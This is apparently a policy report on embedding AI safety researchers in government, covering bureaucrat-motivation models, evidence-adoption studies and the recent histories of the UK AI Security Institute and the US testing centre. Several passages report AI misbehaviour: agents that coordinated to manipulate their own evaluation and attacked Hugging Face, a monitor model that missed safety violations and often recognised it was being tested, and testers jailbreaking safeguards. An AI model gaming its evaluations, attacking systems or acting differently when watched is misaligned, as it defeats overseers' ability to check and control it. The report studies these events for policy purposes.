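Bias can also be useful, because somebody has to do the work of becoming an expert, and *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) argues that in government it will be the people with strong views. Its model has two kinds of official. "Zealots" care about policy, while "slackers" care only about material rewards. Either can put in the effort to master the agency's subject, but much of that knowledge is worthless in any other job. The legislature cannot pay officials extra for learning, and outside jobs pay better, so slackers never learn and soon leave. Zealots will learn if they get control over policy, which only they value. The legislature therefore has to give expert officials discretion, and their jobs have to be secure enough for the effort to be worthwhile.

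The legislature sometimes does better to grant no discretion, either because zealots want something very different from what it wants or because the subject is so predictable that expertise adds little. Officials then carry out a fixed policy, learn nothing beyond the routine and leave early. Gailmard and Patty conclude that a legislature can have either "politicized competence" or no competence. Their model has no ideal civil servant, both expert and indifferent to policy, because an official who doesn't care about policy has no reason to become an expert. In the testing example, the agency head may have to choose between a committed expert who causes a loss of 1 and a neutral official who never studied the subject and causes a loss of 4.

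Job security is a hard condition for embedded researchers to meet, since fellowships are short and staff loans are easy to end. A safety researcher arrives with knowledge of frontier models but has to learn the agency's procedures, data and past disputes on the job, and a short posting gives little reason to make the effort. DARPA's programme managers come closer to what the model requires because they have longer terms and budgets. The model fits embedded researchers only loosely, however, because a fellow who plans a career in Washington can take much of that learning to the next post. Knowledge of frontier models also pays well elsewhere, unlike the agency-specific expertise that Gailmard and Patty describe, so it is harder for an agency to keep anyone who has it.

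Zealots in the model also have less reason to stay when their successors are likely to be zealots, since a successor would learn the subject and push policy the same way. Each committed official matters more in an agency that attracts few other committed people. This strengthens the earlier case for obscure posts, provided they give the official some discretion.

Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argues that agencies should prefer biased staff, though the best direction of bias depends on the work. The paper's 2004 version explains the mechanism. Reaching an accurate decision about a client takes effort that an official's superior cannot see. Sympathy for clients makes an official work harder when the clients themselves want accuracy. A heart patient wants bypass surgery only if it is necessary, so a sympathetic doctor diagnoses carefully. Someone who has cheated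 on their taxes wants the inspector to miss it, so an inspector who sympathises with taxpayers has less reason to look closely, and the tax office does better with somewhat hostile inspectors.

AI companies can resemble either kind of client. A developer who wants to find a dangerous flaw before release is like the patient, and a tester friendly to the company will do careful work. A developer who fears that a flaw will delay a profitable release is more like the tax cheat, and the agency gains from a tester who suspects the worst. That is a good argument for hiring safety researchers as inspectors, but it depends on the 2004 version's assumption that the superior can see whatever evidence the official has found. Under that assumption, bias affects how hard the official looks but not what the official reports. In AI testing, a superior may lack the technical knowledge to check the evidence,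 so a hostile tester could exaggerate a flaw and a friendly one could play it down.

*The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* predicts that if applicants' views differ enough, an agency's posts will fill with people from both extremes, those it most wants and those it least wants, while moderates stay away. At an AI regulator, these might be committed sceptics and people who hope to work for the companies later. A later section covers revolving-door studies that examine this pattern. Stronger financial incentives can make recruitment worse by attracting people who care less about the work. Horizon's newer scheme runs some risk of this because it pays much higher salaries.

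### Mayors, city departments and evidence

Two field studies measured what officials did when researchers gave them evidence. Both followed real policies for more than a year, though neither concerned AI or embedded staff.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested whether briefing Brazilian mayors on research changed what their municipalities did. The research was a set of trials which had found that reminder letters to taxpayers increased tax payments. Of 1,818 mayors at a national convention in 2016, the researchers randomly invited 881 to a 45-minute session on the trials, and the other 937 served as controls. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. When the researchers surveyed municipal officials 15 to 24 months later, 32 per cent of the control municipalities were using reminders, and attending the session had raised the probability of using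 them by 10 percentage points. If the invitation worked only through attendance, just under four more municipalities used reminders for every hundred mayors invited.

In a companion experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, could learn the results of studies on early-childhood programmes. They gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see a result. Most then shifted their beliefs towards it, though about a quarter did not change theirs. They trusted large studies more than small ones, but by less than statistical theory suggests. A Colombian study had nearly eleven times as many participants as a Jamaican one, but the officials gave it less than twice the weight.

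This is encouraging for anyone who briefs officials, since some leaders evidently lacked information rather than willingness. It is a weaker argument for embedding, because the mayors got their information from a presenter at a convention, not from someone working in their town halls. An insider would have to do more than the presenter did, perhaps by raising the subject on the day a decision is due. The policy was also very easy to adopt. Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, a trusted association of municipalities hosted the session, and a Brazilian mayor has wide power to act alone. A rule that delays the release of an AI model is expensive, companies will fight it, and several agencies may have to agree. There are also no randomised trials of ways to prevent loss of control that an insider could present to a minister.

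Officials can ignore evidence even when they helped to produce it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that uses psychology to improve government letters and messages. City staff had helped to design each message and had dealt with most legal and political objections before the trial began. Even so, the cities adopted the new message after only 20 of the trials, or 27 per cent. The results made little difference. Cities adopted 30 per cent of the messages that had a positive and statistically significant effect, and 25 per cent of those that seemed to make things worse.

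Adoption depended far more on whether the city had already been sending something similar. Cities adopted the change in 14 of the 21 trials that altered an existing letter or email (67 per cent), but kept the new message in only 6 of the 52 trials that introduced one (12 per cent). DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to inertia. A city already has staff and a schedule for an existing letter, so it can send the better wording with the next batch, but somebody has to set up a new mailing again after the trial. The cities did not assign messages to the two groups at random, so a hidden difference could explain part of the gap, though it was just as large among trials within the same city. Academics and specialists in this kind of work had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points, a fifth of the actual one.

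An embedded researcher should therefore look first for a procedure that already exists. If the banking supervisor sends out an annual questionnaire about software suppliers, the researcher could add two questions about shared frontier models, and the answers would come in every year without anyone having to push for them. A separate AI risk review would need staff, a budget and a manager's continuing attention. However, existing procedures were designed for older problems, so the easiest changes may matter least to the safety agenda. A purchasing checklist can include a question about whether a supplier has tested its model, but adding questions to it won't address a gradual loss of human influence over the economy.

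Staying in the post may help too. Cities adopted the new message in 33 per cent of trials where someone who had worked on it was still in the department, and in 19 per cent of those where everyone involved had left. The groups were small (46 and 27 trials), so chance could account for the difference. DellaVigna and colleagues asked city officials what would most help them to adopt successful messages. They named priority from their leaders as a key factor and rated stronger evidence among the least helpful. A safety researcher whose memo has gone unanswered may therefore gain more by finding a senior official who wants the change than by running another test. But these cities had already agreed that collecting unpaid fines or recruiting police officers was worth doing. A safety researcher in a treasury or a defence ministry may first have to persuade colleagues that the problem exists.

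## What have safety researchers achieved in the UK AI Security Institute?

The institute began as a taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023 with £100 million to study the most advanced AI models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge that June. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. It now has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, both large for a body of this kind. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, which is generous for the civil service but well below what the leading AI companies pay.

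The institute is a research organisation inside a ministry, and no Act of Parliament gives it powers of its own. It cannot order a company to hand over a model, so it relies on developers to let it test their models. Ministers can give it work or money, or take either away, without passing a law. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest Budget put another £500 million into a group of aims that includes testing frontier AI, but that money also covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

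### Two careers

Geoffrey Irving agreed to join as a research director in December 2023 and started the following April. Besides the slow progress and staff shortage mentioned earlier, he had a more personal reason. Technical safety work inside an AI company also speeds up AI progress in general. Irving thought the benefits often outweighed this but found the arguments uncomfortable to live with day to day. The new job also gave him a lot of freedom. When he asked what there would be to do if the institute already had people running tests, someone replied, "What do you think?", and he wrote a long list on the whiteboard.

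Much of Irving's early work was on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power have written them for decades. Irving's team outlined what safety cases for AI models would need to contain, from models too weak to do severe harm to models capable enough that misalignment is a concern.

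By 2026 Irving was chief scientist and about to leave. In his farewell essay, *Reflections on AISI*, he estimates that he spent 80 per cent of his advising time on safety cases at first, and that by the end he spent 20 per cent on alignment and the rest across most of the institute's research teams. He also found that government got in the way less over time, because officials who use their freedom to produce results tend to be given more. The delegation model in the previous section predicts this for an expert who has earned a superior's trust. However, Irving is describing his own success, and people who lost freedom may be less likely to write about it.

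He left for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a non-profit that will research alignment, and he remains an adviser to the institute. He says that his reasons for joining still hold, and he invites experienced researchers to apply for his job. When he left DeepMind, he assumed he was giving up technical safety research for policy advice, because the research he cared about needed a company's models and computing power. He now calls this "a bad take". He argues that safety teams in companies settle on a narrow range of strategies, partly through groupthink, and that independent organisations can try the others.

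Irving concludes that the institute's work is sometimes good because it happens inside the British government, and sometimes because the institute is in effect an independent research organisation full of talented people. Only work that needed to be done inside government counts in favour of placing researchers there, because a charity could have paid for the rest.

Jade Leung's career depended much more on that place in government. Leung had helped to lead the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began in Oxford, and had worked on governance at OpenAI. At the institute, Leung became chief technology officer and later also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2026 the government made Leung the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to its AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Because one person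 holds both roles, a worrying test result can reach the prime minister without first going through a department.

Leung has probably had more chances than Irving to change a decision, but there is less evidence that Leung did so, because advice to a prime minister is confidential. The position also limits public criticism, since an adviser who publicly attacked the government's AI policy would soon lose the job.

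### What the work changed

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that Britain hosted with South Korea. Each company agreed to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that level. Irving writes that in his first few days he had to give input on the wording to make sure the technical details were right. He then travelled to Seoul with the British delegation.

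This is a very direct link between an embedded researcher and an international text, and it required a government post, since outsiders rarely see such drafts. Its importance is harder to judge, because without the drafts outsiders can't tell whether Irving corrected a definition or rescued a commitment. The companies also set their own thresholds, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published such frameworks before the summit.

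Inspect, a free software toolkit the institute released the same month, has had a wider but less dramatic effect. A tester writes a task, and Inspect gives it to a model, lets the model use tools such as a command line inside a sealed-off computer, and scores the result. Other evaluators have adopted it, including METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models. When two organisations use the same toolkit, each can rerun the other's tests and find out why their results differ. But METR had built its own toolkit before Inspect existed, so a non-profit could have done this work.

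The institute's clearest effects on products come from attacking safeguards, the filters and training that stop a model from helping with, say, a biological weapon. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the institute's staff had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that it had made changes in response. Anthropic reported in the same month that British and American government testers had found a general method of disguising harmful requests so that its filters missed them. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards rather than fixing only that weakness.

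The institute's effect is easy to trace here, because a tester found a weakness and the company fixed it. The testers could also examine safeguards that the companies had not yet released, which few outsiders get to do. However, companies also hire private testers, who might have found some of the same weaknesses, and both accounts come from firms that benefit from looking well tested. Irving adds that this is the easier part of the job. Developers and testers agree on how people might misuse a model for biological weapons, and the defences already exist, so the institute can concentrate on breaking them.

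People agree much less about loss of control, even about whether the threat is plausible. When the institute began to study AI control (limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its users), no developer had defences to test, so the researchers split into two teams, one to simulate defences and the other to attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors to look for misbehaviour by their AI agents. Irving is pleased about this but doesn't claim that the institute caused it.

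The institute also funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with an initial £15 million. Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, was among the funders. Any effect will depend on the research the grants pay for, and alignment research is slow. Irving describes it as a portfolio of bets, none of them very likely to work.

The institute's findings reached far more people with its tests of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Its testers found that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model they had examined before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). In the letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), two ministers told business leaders on 15 April that AI models were starting to do work that had previously taken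 rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems. One of the ministers was Liz Kendall, the science secretary, whose department contained the institute.

The test result had a short route to the ministers, but other things could also have prompted them. Anthropic had already announced what Mythos could do, and the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, published a warning at about the same time. The institute most likely contributed by independently confirming Anthropic's claims. Ministers are in a much better position to warn people when they have a government test result, because repeating a company's boast about its own product comes close to advertising it.

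### The letter of 29 November 2026

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI systems that help to build their successors. The four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) described how far this had gone and how poorly current safety methods might cope. If AI did all of this work without human involvement, the process would be recursive self-improvement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the next day, explains the worry as a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. The primer also says that progress could slow down.

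The directors' evidence that AI already does much of this work came largely from the companies. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). OpenAI valued its researchers' use of AI agents in September at about twice what it paid those researchers, excluding shares. Each OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year (ai-monitor, 2026, *#waskannschonpassieren*, a German blog post on the letter). METR estimated that this help had roughly doubled the speed at which models improve.

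According to Faisal, the directors told Burnham that nobody yet knows how to make an AI model reliably do what its developers want. One difficulty is the scale of the work. About 30,000 agents run at once on Anthropic's internal platform, and people read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that an automated monitor flags. Companies therefore rely on AI to monitor AI. When the institute's staff asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to review records of another model's behaviour, Astra missed 19 per cent of the known safety violations.

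It did much worse, missing 51 per cent, when it could also see the other model's written reasoning. That reasoning can reveal a plan to break a rule, but perhaps it also contains excuses that a reviewer finds persuasive. GPT-6.2 Astra also suspected that it was being tested in 85 per cent of runs, even though the testers had tried to disguise the tests, so its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it would behave outside a test.

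These measurements are the best argument in the letter for having safety researchers in government. An official without that background could have collected the companies' figures on automation, but it takes someone who has thought about misaligned models to ask whether a model can detect it is being tested, or whether one model will catch another breaking the rules. Civil servants could then present the answers to a prime minister as percentages.

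On Monday 30 November, Burnham read the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of House of Commons committees question the prime minister, passages from the letter. They included the directors' conclusion, which The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes at length. The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham called this a dangerous tipping point and said that humans must always keep control over AI systems.

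He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The compact would rest on four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. The institute must publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and other countries will be able to draw on the institute's expertise.

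Government researchers wrote to the prime minister about loss of control, and a day later he repeated their words to Parliament. This is weaker evidence of embedding's influence than it appears, because the policy seems to predate the letter. A Cabinet committee and an international compact take more than a day to design. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, opened by reminding Burnham that he had "already said" AI would be central to the G20 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office released its account of the speech ten minutes before it released the letter, and the institute had its primer ready for the same day. This suggests a planned announcement in which the letter supplied the public evidence.

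Burnham also had other reasons to act. A cyberattack, probably with help from AI, had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before. Britain's cyber-defence agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. On the Saturday, a day before the date on the letter, Burnham had asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, how worried they were about the pace of progress. Byrne says that many of Burnham's principles appeared in a report his committee had published a fortnight earlier. As the committee's chair, he has an interest in saying so, but the report does call for independent verification and incident reporting, two of the four principles.

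The institute may still have influenced Burnham before anyone drafted the letter. The Prime Minister's Office says that he formed his view over several days of conversations with the institute and company leaders. Burnham also read out the phrase "highly uncertain", which is some evidence of the institute's influence, because a politician who only wanted expert cover for a plan would have had little reason to include it. He also chose to speak about AI systems that build themselves, although the attack on the pensions department would have justified a speech about cyber defence alone. However, Byrne had asked him about such systems and said that the subject had been under urgent debate for a month.

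The sequence therefore shows that the prime minister trusted the institute enough to quote it in public and give it more work, but not whether he would have said anything different without it. Earlier briefing notes, or a record of who asked for the letter and when, might settle that. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered the institute's help with independent testing. It would be easier to credit the institute with a change of policy if he had announced a rule that companies must follow.

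### Seventeen days without access

In September 2026, two months before the letter, the White House asked AI companies to withhold models from the institute, which had little power to insist on access. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, and Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised this with Burnham in the House of Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The institute regained access after 17 days.

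A 17-day interruption in access can be longer than the period a company leaves for outside testing before a release. If it falls at the wrong moment, the institute gets the model at the same time as everyone else, including criminals, and can no longer report weaknesses while there is time to fix them. Reporting weaknesses before release was the institute's work with the clearest effects on products. The law gave the institute no way to demand the models, so Britain could not have stopped the interruption from lasting months.

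It also weakens the case for embedding described at the start, which relied on access that outsiders lack. The institute's researchers have that access only as long as American companies want to give it and the American government doesn't object. Belonging to a foreign government may have been a disadvantage, since the White House's request singled out the institute. An independent group of testers might have kept its access, though it would not have had a prime minister to argue for it.

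### Is the design still adequate?

Parliament has also asked, in a letter on its website, whether companies' voluntary commitments are still sufficient after an incident in July 2026, or whether the government is considering new legal requirements. In that incident, some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated to manipulate their own evaluation, and about 700 of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI found out when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

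The Commons business committee asked the institute for a meeting in July, but its request "went unconfirmed" for almost two months, as Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's two directors. The committee waited that long even though the institute can get a letter to the prime minister read out within a day. The institute eventually gave evidence on 13 October, after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had explained why they left and representatives of four AI companies had answered questions, according to Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

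The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed in November. It lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, of a power to stop a dangerous system, and of controls on the models that companies use internally. Before it won the 2024 election, Labour had promised in its manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, oliritchie argues that this promise relied on hypothetical future abilities, but that models such as Mythos now have those abilities.

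The present design is reasonable because companies show the institute unreleased models and unfinished safeguards, and they might show less to a body that could fine them or block a launch. The institute also keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful AI, a benefit that Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, sets against the growing calls for regulation. The November letter, in which the directors criticised OpenAI's current model by name, is evidence that the institute does not go easy on companies even though it depends on their goodwill. But the criticism came after the model's release, when bad results could no longer delay the launch.

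Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in September that the risks have grown and that countries must build up their defences because testing AI isn't enough (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). Stronger defences would help against criminals who use AI to break into computer systems, but much less against the loss of control that the directors described two months later, which could begin inside a company before it has released anything.

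The same problem also limits the usefulness of a legal power. Britain can make access for testers a condition of selling a model to British customers. But according to the letter, as reported by ai-monitor, companies use their most capable models internally for months before any government tester sees them. They may never sell some of these models, and a condition of sale would not cover those. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could regulate its work there directly. OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work in California, and if the White House told them to refuse a British demand, they would have to disobey one government or the other. A statute would still have changed the September dispute, because withholding a model would then have broken British law.

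## What happened to safety researchers in the US government's AI testing centre?

The US centre has much the same task as the British institute and no more legal power. President Biden called for it in his October 2023 executive order on AI, and the Commerce Department set it up the following month as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Congress has never passed a law creating it or defining its duties, so President Trump's administration was able to rename it, change its work and replace its head without asking Congress.

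### From safety to standards

In April 2024 the department named Paul Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety. Christiano had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI and is one of the best-known researchers in the field. Before the appointment, the press reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over it because they thought his links to effective altruism would damage the agency's reputation for objectivity. Rob Reich, a political philosopher, joined as an adviser the same year, on loan from Stanford. The institute also signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial wiki, gives the institute's first budget as $10 million.

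Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, the month after Trump returned to office. Later that month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss hundreds of probationary employees, who are in their first year or two in a federal post and are much easier to dismiss than established staff. The institute was only fifteen months old, so many of its researchers were on probation. New public bodies are often the easiest for an outsider to enter, but anyone who joins one early runs the same risk. Christiano stayed, and enough of the technical staff remained for testing to continue.

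In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Under its new mandate, the centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The mandate did not mention loss of control. The closest reference was to "covert, malicious behavior", and it applied only to the AI systems of America's adversaries.

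This narrowed the safety agenda on paper, but the practical effect is less clear because the institute's testers already worked on cyber and biological risks. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the centre was expected to switch from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept evaluating models.

The next name change meant even less. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported that an executive order required the whole executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". By mid-October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the one from 2025, with "SI" in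 place of "AI".

### Four days in April

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct the centre. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, where he worked on problems such as how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had responded by declaring it a supply-chain risk.

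The Commerce Department gave a different account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall instead. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. A spokesman praised Fall's "scientific leadership" but did not explain why the department had passed over Burns.

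The two versions differ on whether Burns had actually started and who made the decision. Both could still be largely true, since a White House objection would be an obvious reason for a department to change its mind about someone it had just picked.

Burns never made a decision at the centre, so nobody could have judged him on his record there. If his employment history was the reason, the case fits the delegation model's warning that an expert can lose authority because of suspicion alone. There were some grounds for the suspicion. The centre's director oversees tests of Anthropic's models, and watchdogs had made a similar complaint about the Senate fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Anthropic shares would have been a concrete conflict of interest, but neither Mitchell nor Transformer mentions any. A handful of companies employ most of the people who know frontier models well. If a few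 years at one of them disqualifies a candidate, the department has to choose from a much smaller pool and may end up with a director who must rely on others for technical judgement.

Fall came from research administration. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had earlier worked at the Office of Naval Research, according to NDTV.

### Wider testing and less publication

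The centre's access to models grew under Fall. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson told Axios that its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing on updated terms. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could find out what the models could do without restrictions. Specialists from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

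All of this was voluntary. Later in May the department removed a section describing the three new agreements from its website, and Transformer could find no explanation.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before wider release, down from a reported 90 days in an earlier draft. The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. Some officials thought this gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting.

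A week later the Journal reported that administration officials, including the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. The centre could keep testing and share its results inside government.

There was a respectable argument for the pause. The administration was worried that people would use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons, and a detailed report on what a model can do might help them choose one. But the public also lost an independent check on what companies say about their own products. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. He pointed out that outside researchers also build on the centre's findings, and asked the two officials to allow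 publication "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

### Mythos and Fable

The administration's decisions on two Anthropic models that same month are the best available test of the centre's influence. On 12 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic to impose export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its most powerful models. The company needed a licence to give foreigners access, including those inside the United States, and the models went offline. One of the government's worries was jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The controls lasted nearly three weeks.

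The centre's staff were well suited to the question at issue, because they know how to measure whether a safeguard can be broken and what the model will do once it is. They seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. Yet Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence, and that the outcome came from a struggle among people with access to the president, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, treasury secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Lutnick, who formally made the decision, appears to have had less influence.

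Other reports broadly support this. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Wiles did not usually handle day-to-day AI policy but was receptive to Bessent's concern about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. She and Bessent then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review before the controls and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). So no formal step in the process required anyone to read the centre's results.

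In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited the bureau's evaluation of "diversion risks" when he lifted the controls, but he did not credit the centre.

The centre may still have contributed. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, and Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Commerce Department teams led the technical discussions, with the NSA and the Treasury's chief information officer also taking part. The centre's testers may have shown that Anthropic's repairs worked, and the bureau may have relied on their findings without saying so. Transformer also has an interest in the matter, because it argues for a stronger centre and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, pays for many of the AI fellowships described earlier. But other sources support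 its account, and the centre was similarly peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Officials took AI risk seriously enough to impose drastic controls on an American company, but they decided what to do largely without the government's own specialists. That is more worrying than indifference for anyone who hopes to influence policy by joining a technical agency, because a frightening enough test result might persuade indifferent officials to take the risk seriously.

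### Closer to the White House

Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary, though the department's announcement in April had called Fall the centre's next director without mentioning a time limit. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

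On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays the report, adds that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to manage the centre jointly with him. That would have been around the time Burns was removed. If this is right, the White House was already helping to run the centre when Cairncross helped to stop its public reports.

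In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the agency's story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), supporters of the arrangement think being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics fear political appointees will alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry.

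The supporters' argument is reasonable given what happened in June. The centre had the technical results, but people elsewhere made the decision, and an official who works down the corridor from Wiles is more likely to be present for the next one. More money is less certain. Congress provides the centre's regular budget, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

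However, Cairncross, one of the officials to whom the three would report, was also one of those who ordered the pause in publication. Advice that reaches the president through him may carry more weight, but outsiders will be unable to tell whether it was softened on the way. An informal arrangement also leaves few records, so even a congressional committee might struggle to find out later who told the White House what. Nobody has published the three officials' names, so it is unknown whether any of them came from the AI safety field. If any did, the move might give safety researchers more influence while taking senior people away from a small testing team.

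### What the centre still does

Christiano was still head of AI safety when Transformer described the centre in the summer of 2026, more than two years after his appointment and under a president from the other party. Directors came and went within months or days while he stayed in the post below them. Transformer reports that the centre is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington. A safety researcher who wants to stay in government through a change of administration may do better in a technical job than in a top post, where the appointment becomes political.

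The centre released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July, five weeks after the Journal reported the pause, so the Associated Press's statement that it "has stopped publishing its research" goes too far. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it was compared with.

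A joint study with the British institute followed six days later. The testers had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged step 28.5. The testers also gave it 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The most capable models achieved arbitrary code execution, meaning they could run any code, in 20 of these tasks on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the network attack or the browser tasks, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

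An office that had lost its specialists would struggle to produce work this detailed and competent. But both reports are about Chinese models, as is a later one on GLM-5.3. The public can learn from them roughly how far China is behind, which the administration wants to know, but not what the centre has found in unreleased American models. Those models are the most capable, so they matter most for the dangers that brought people like Christiano into government.

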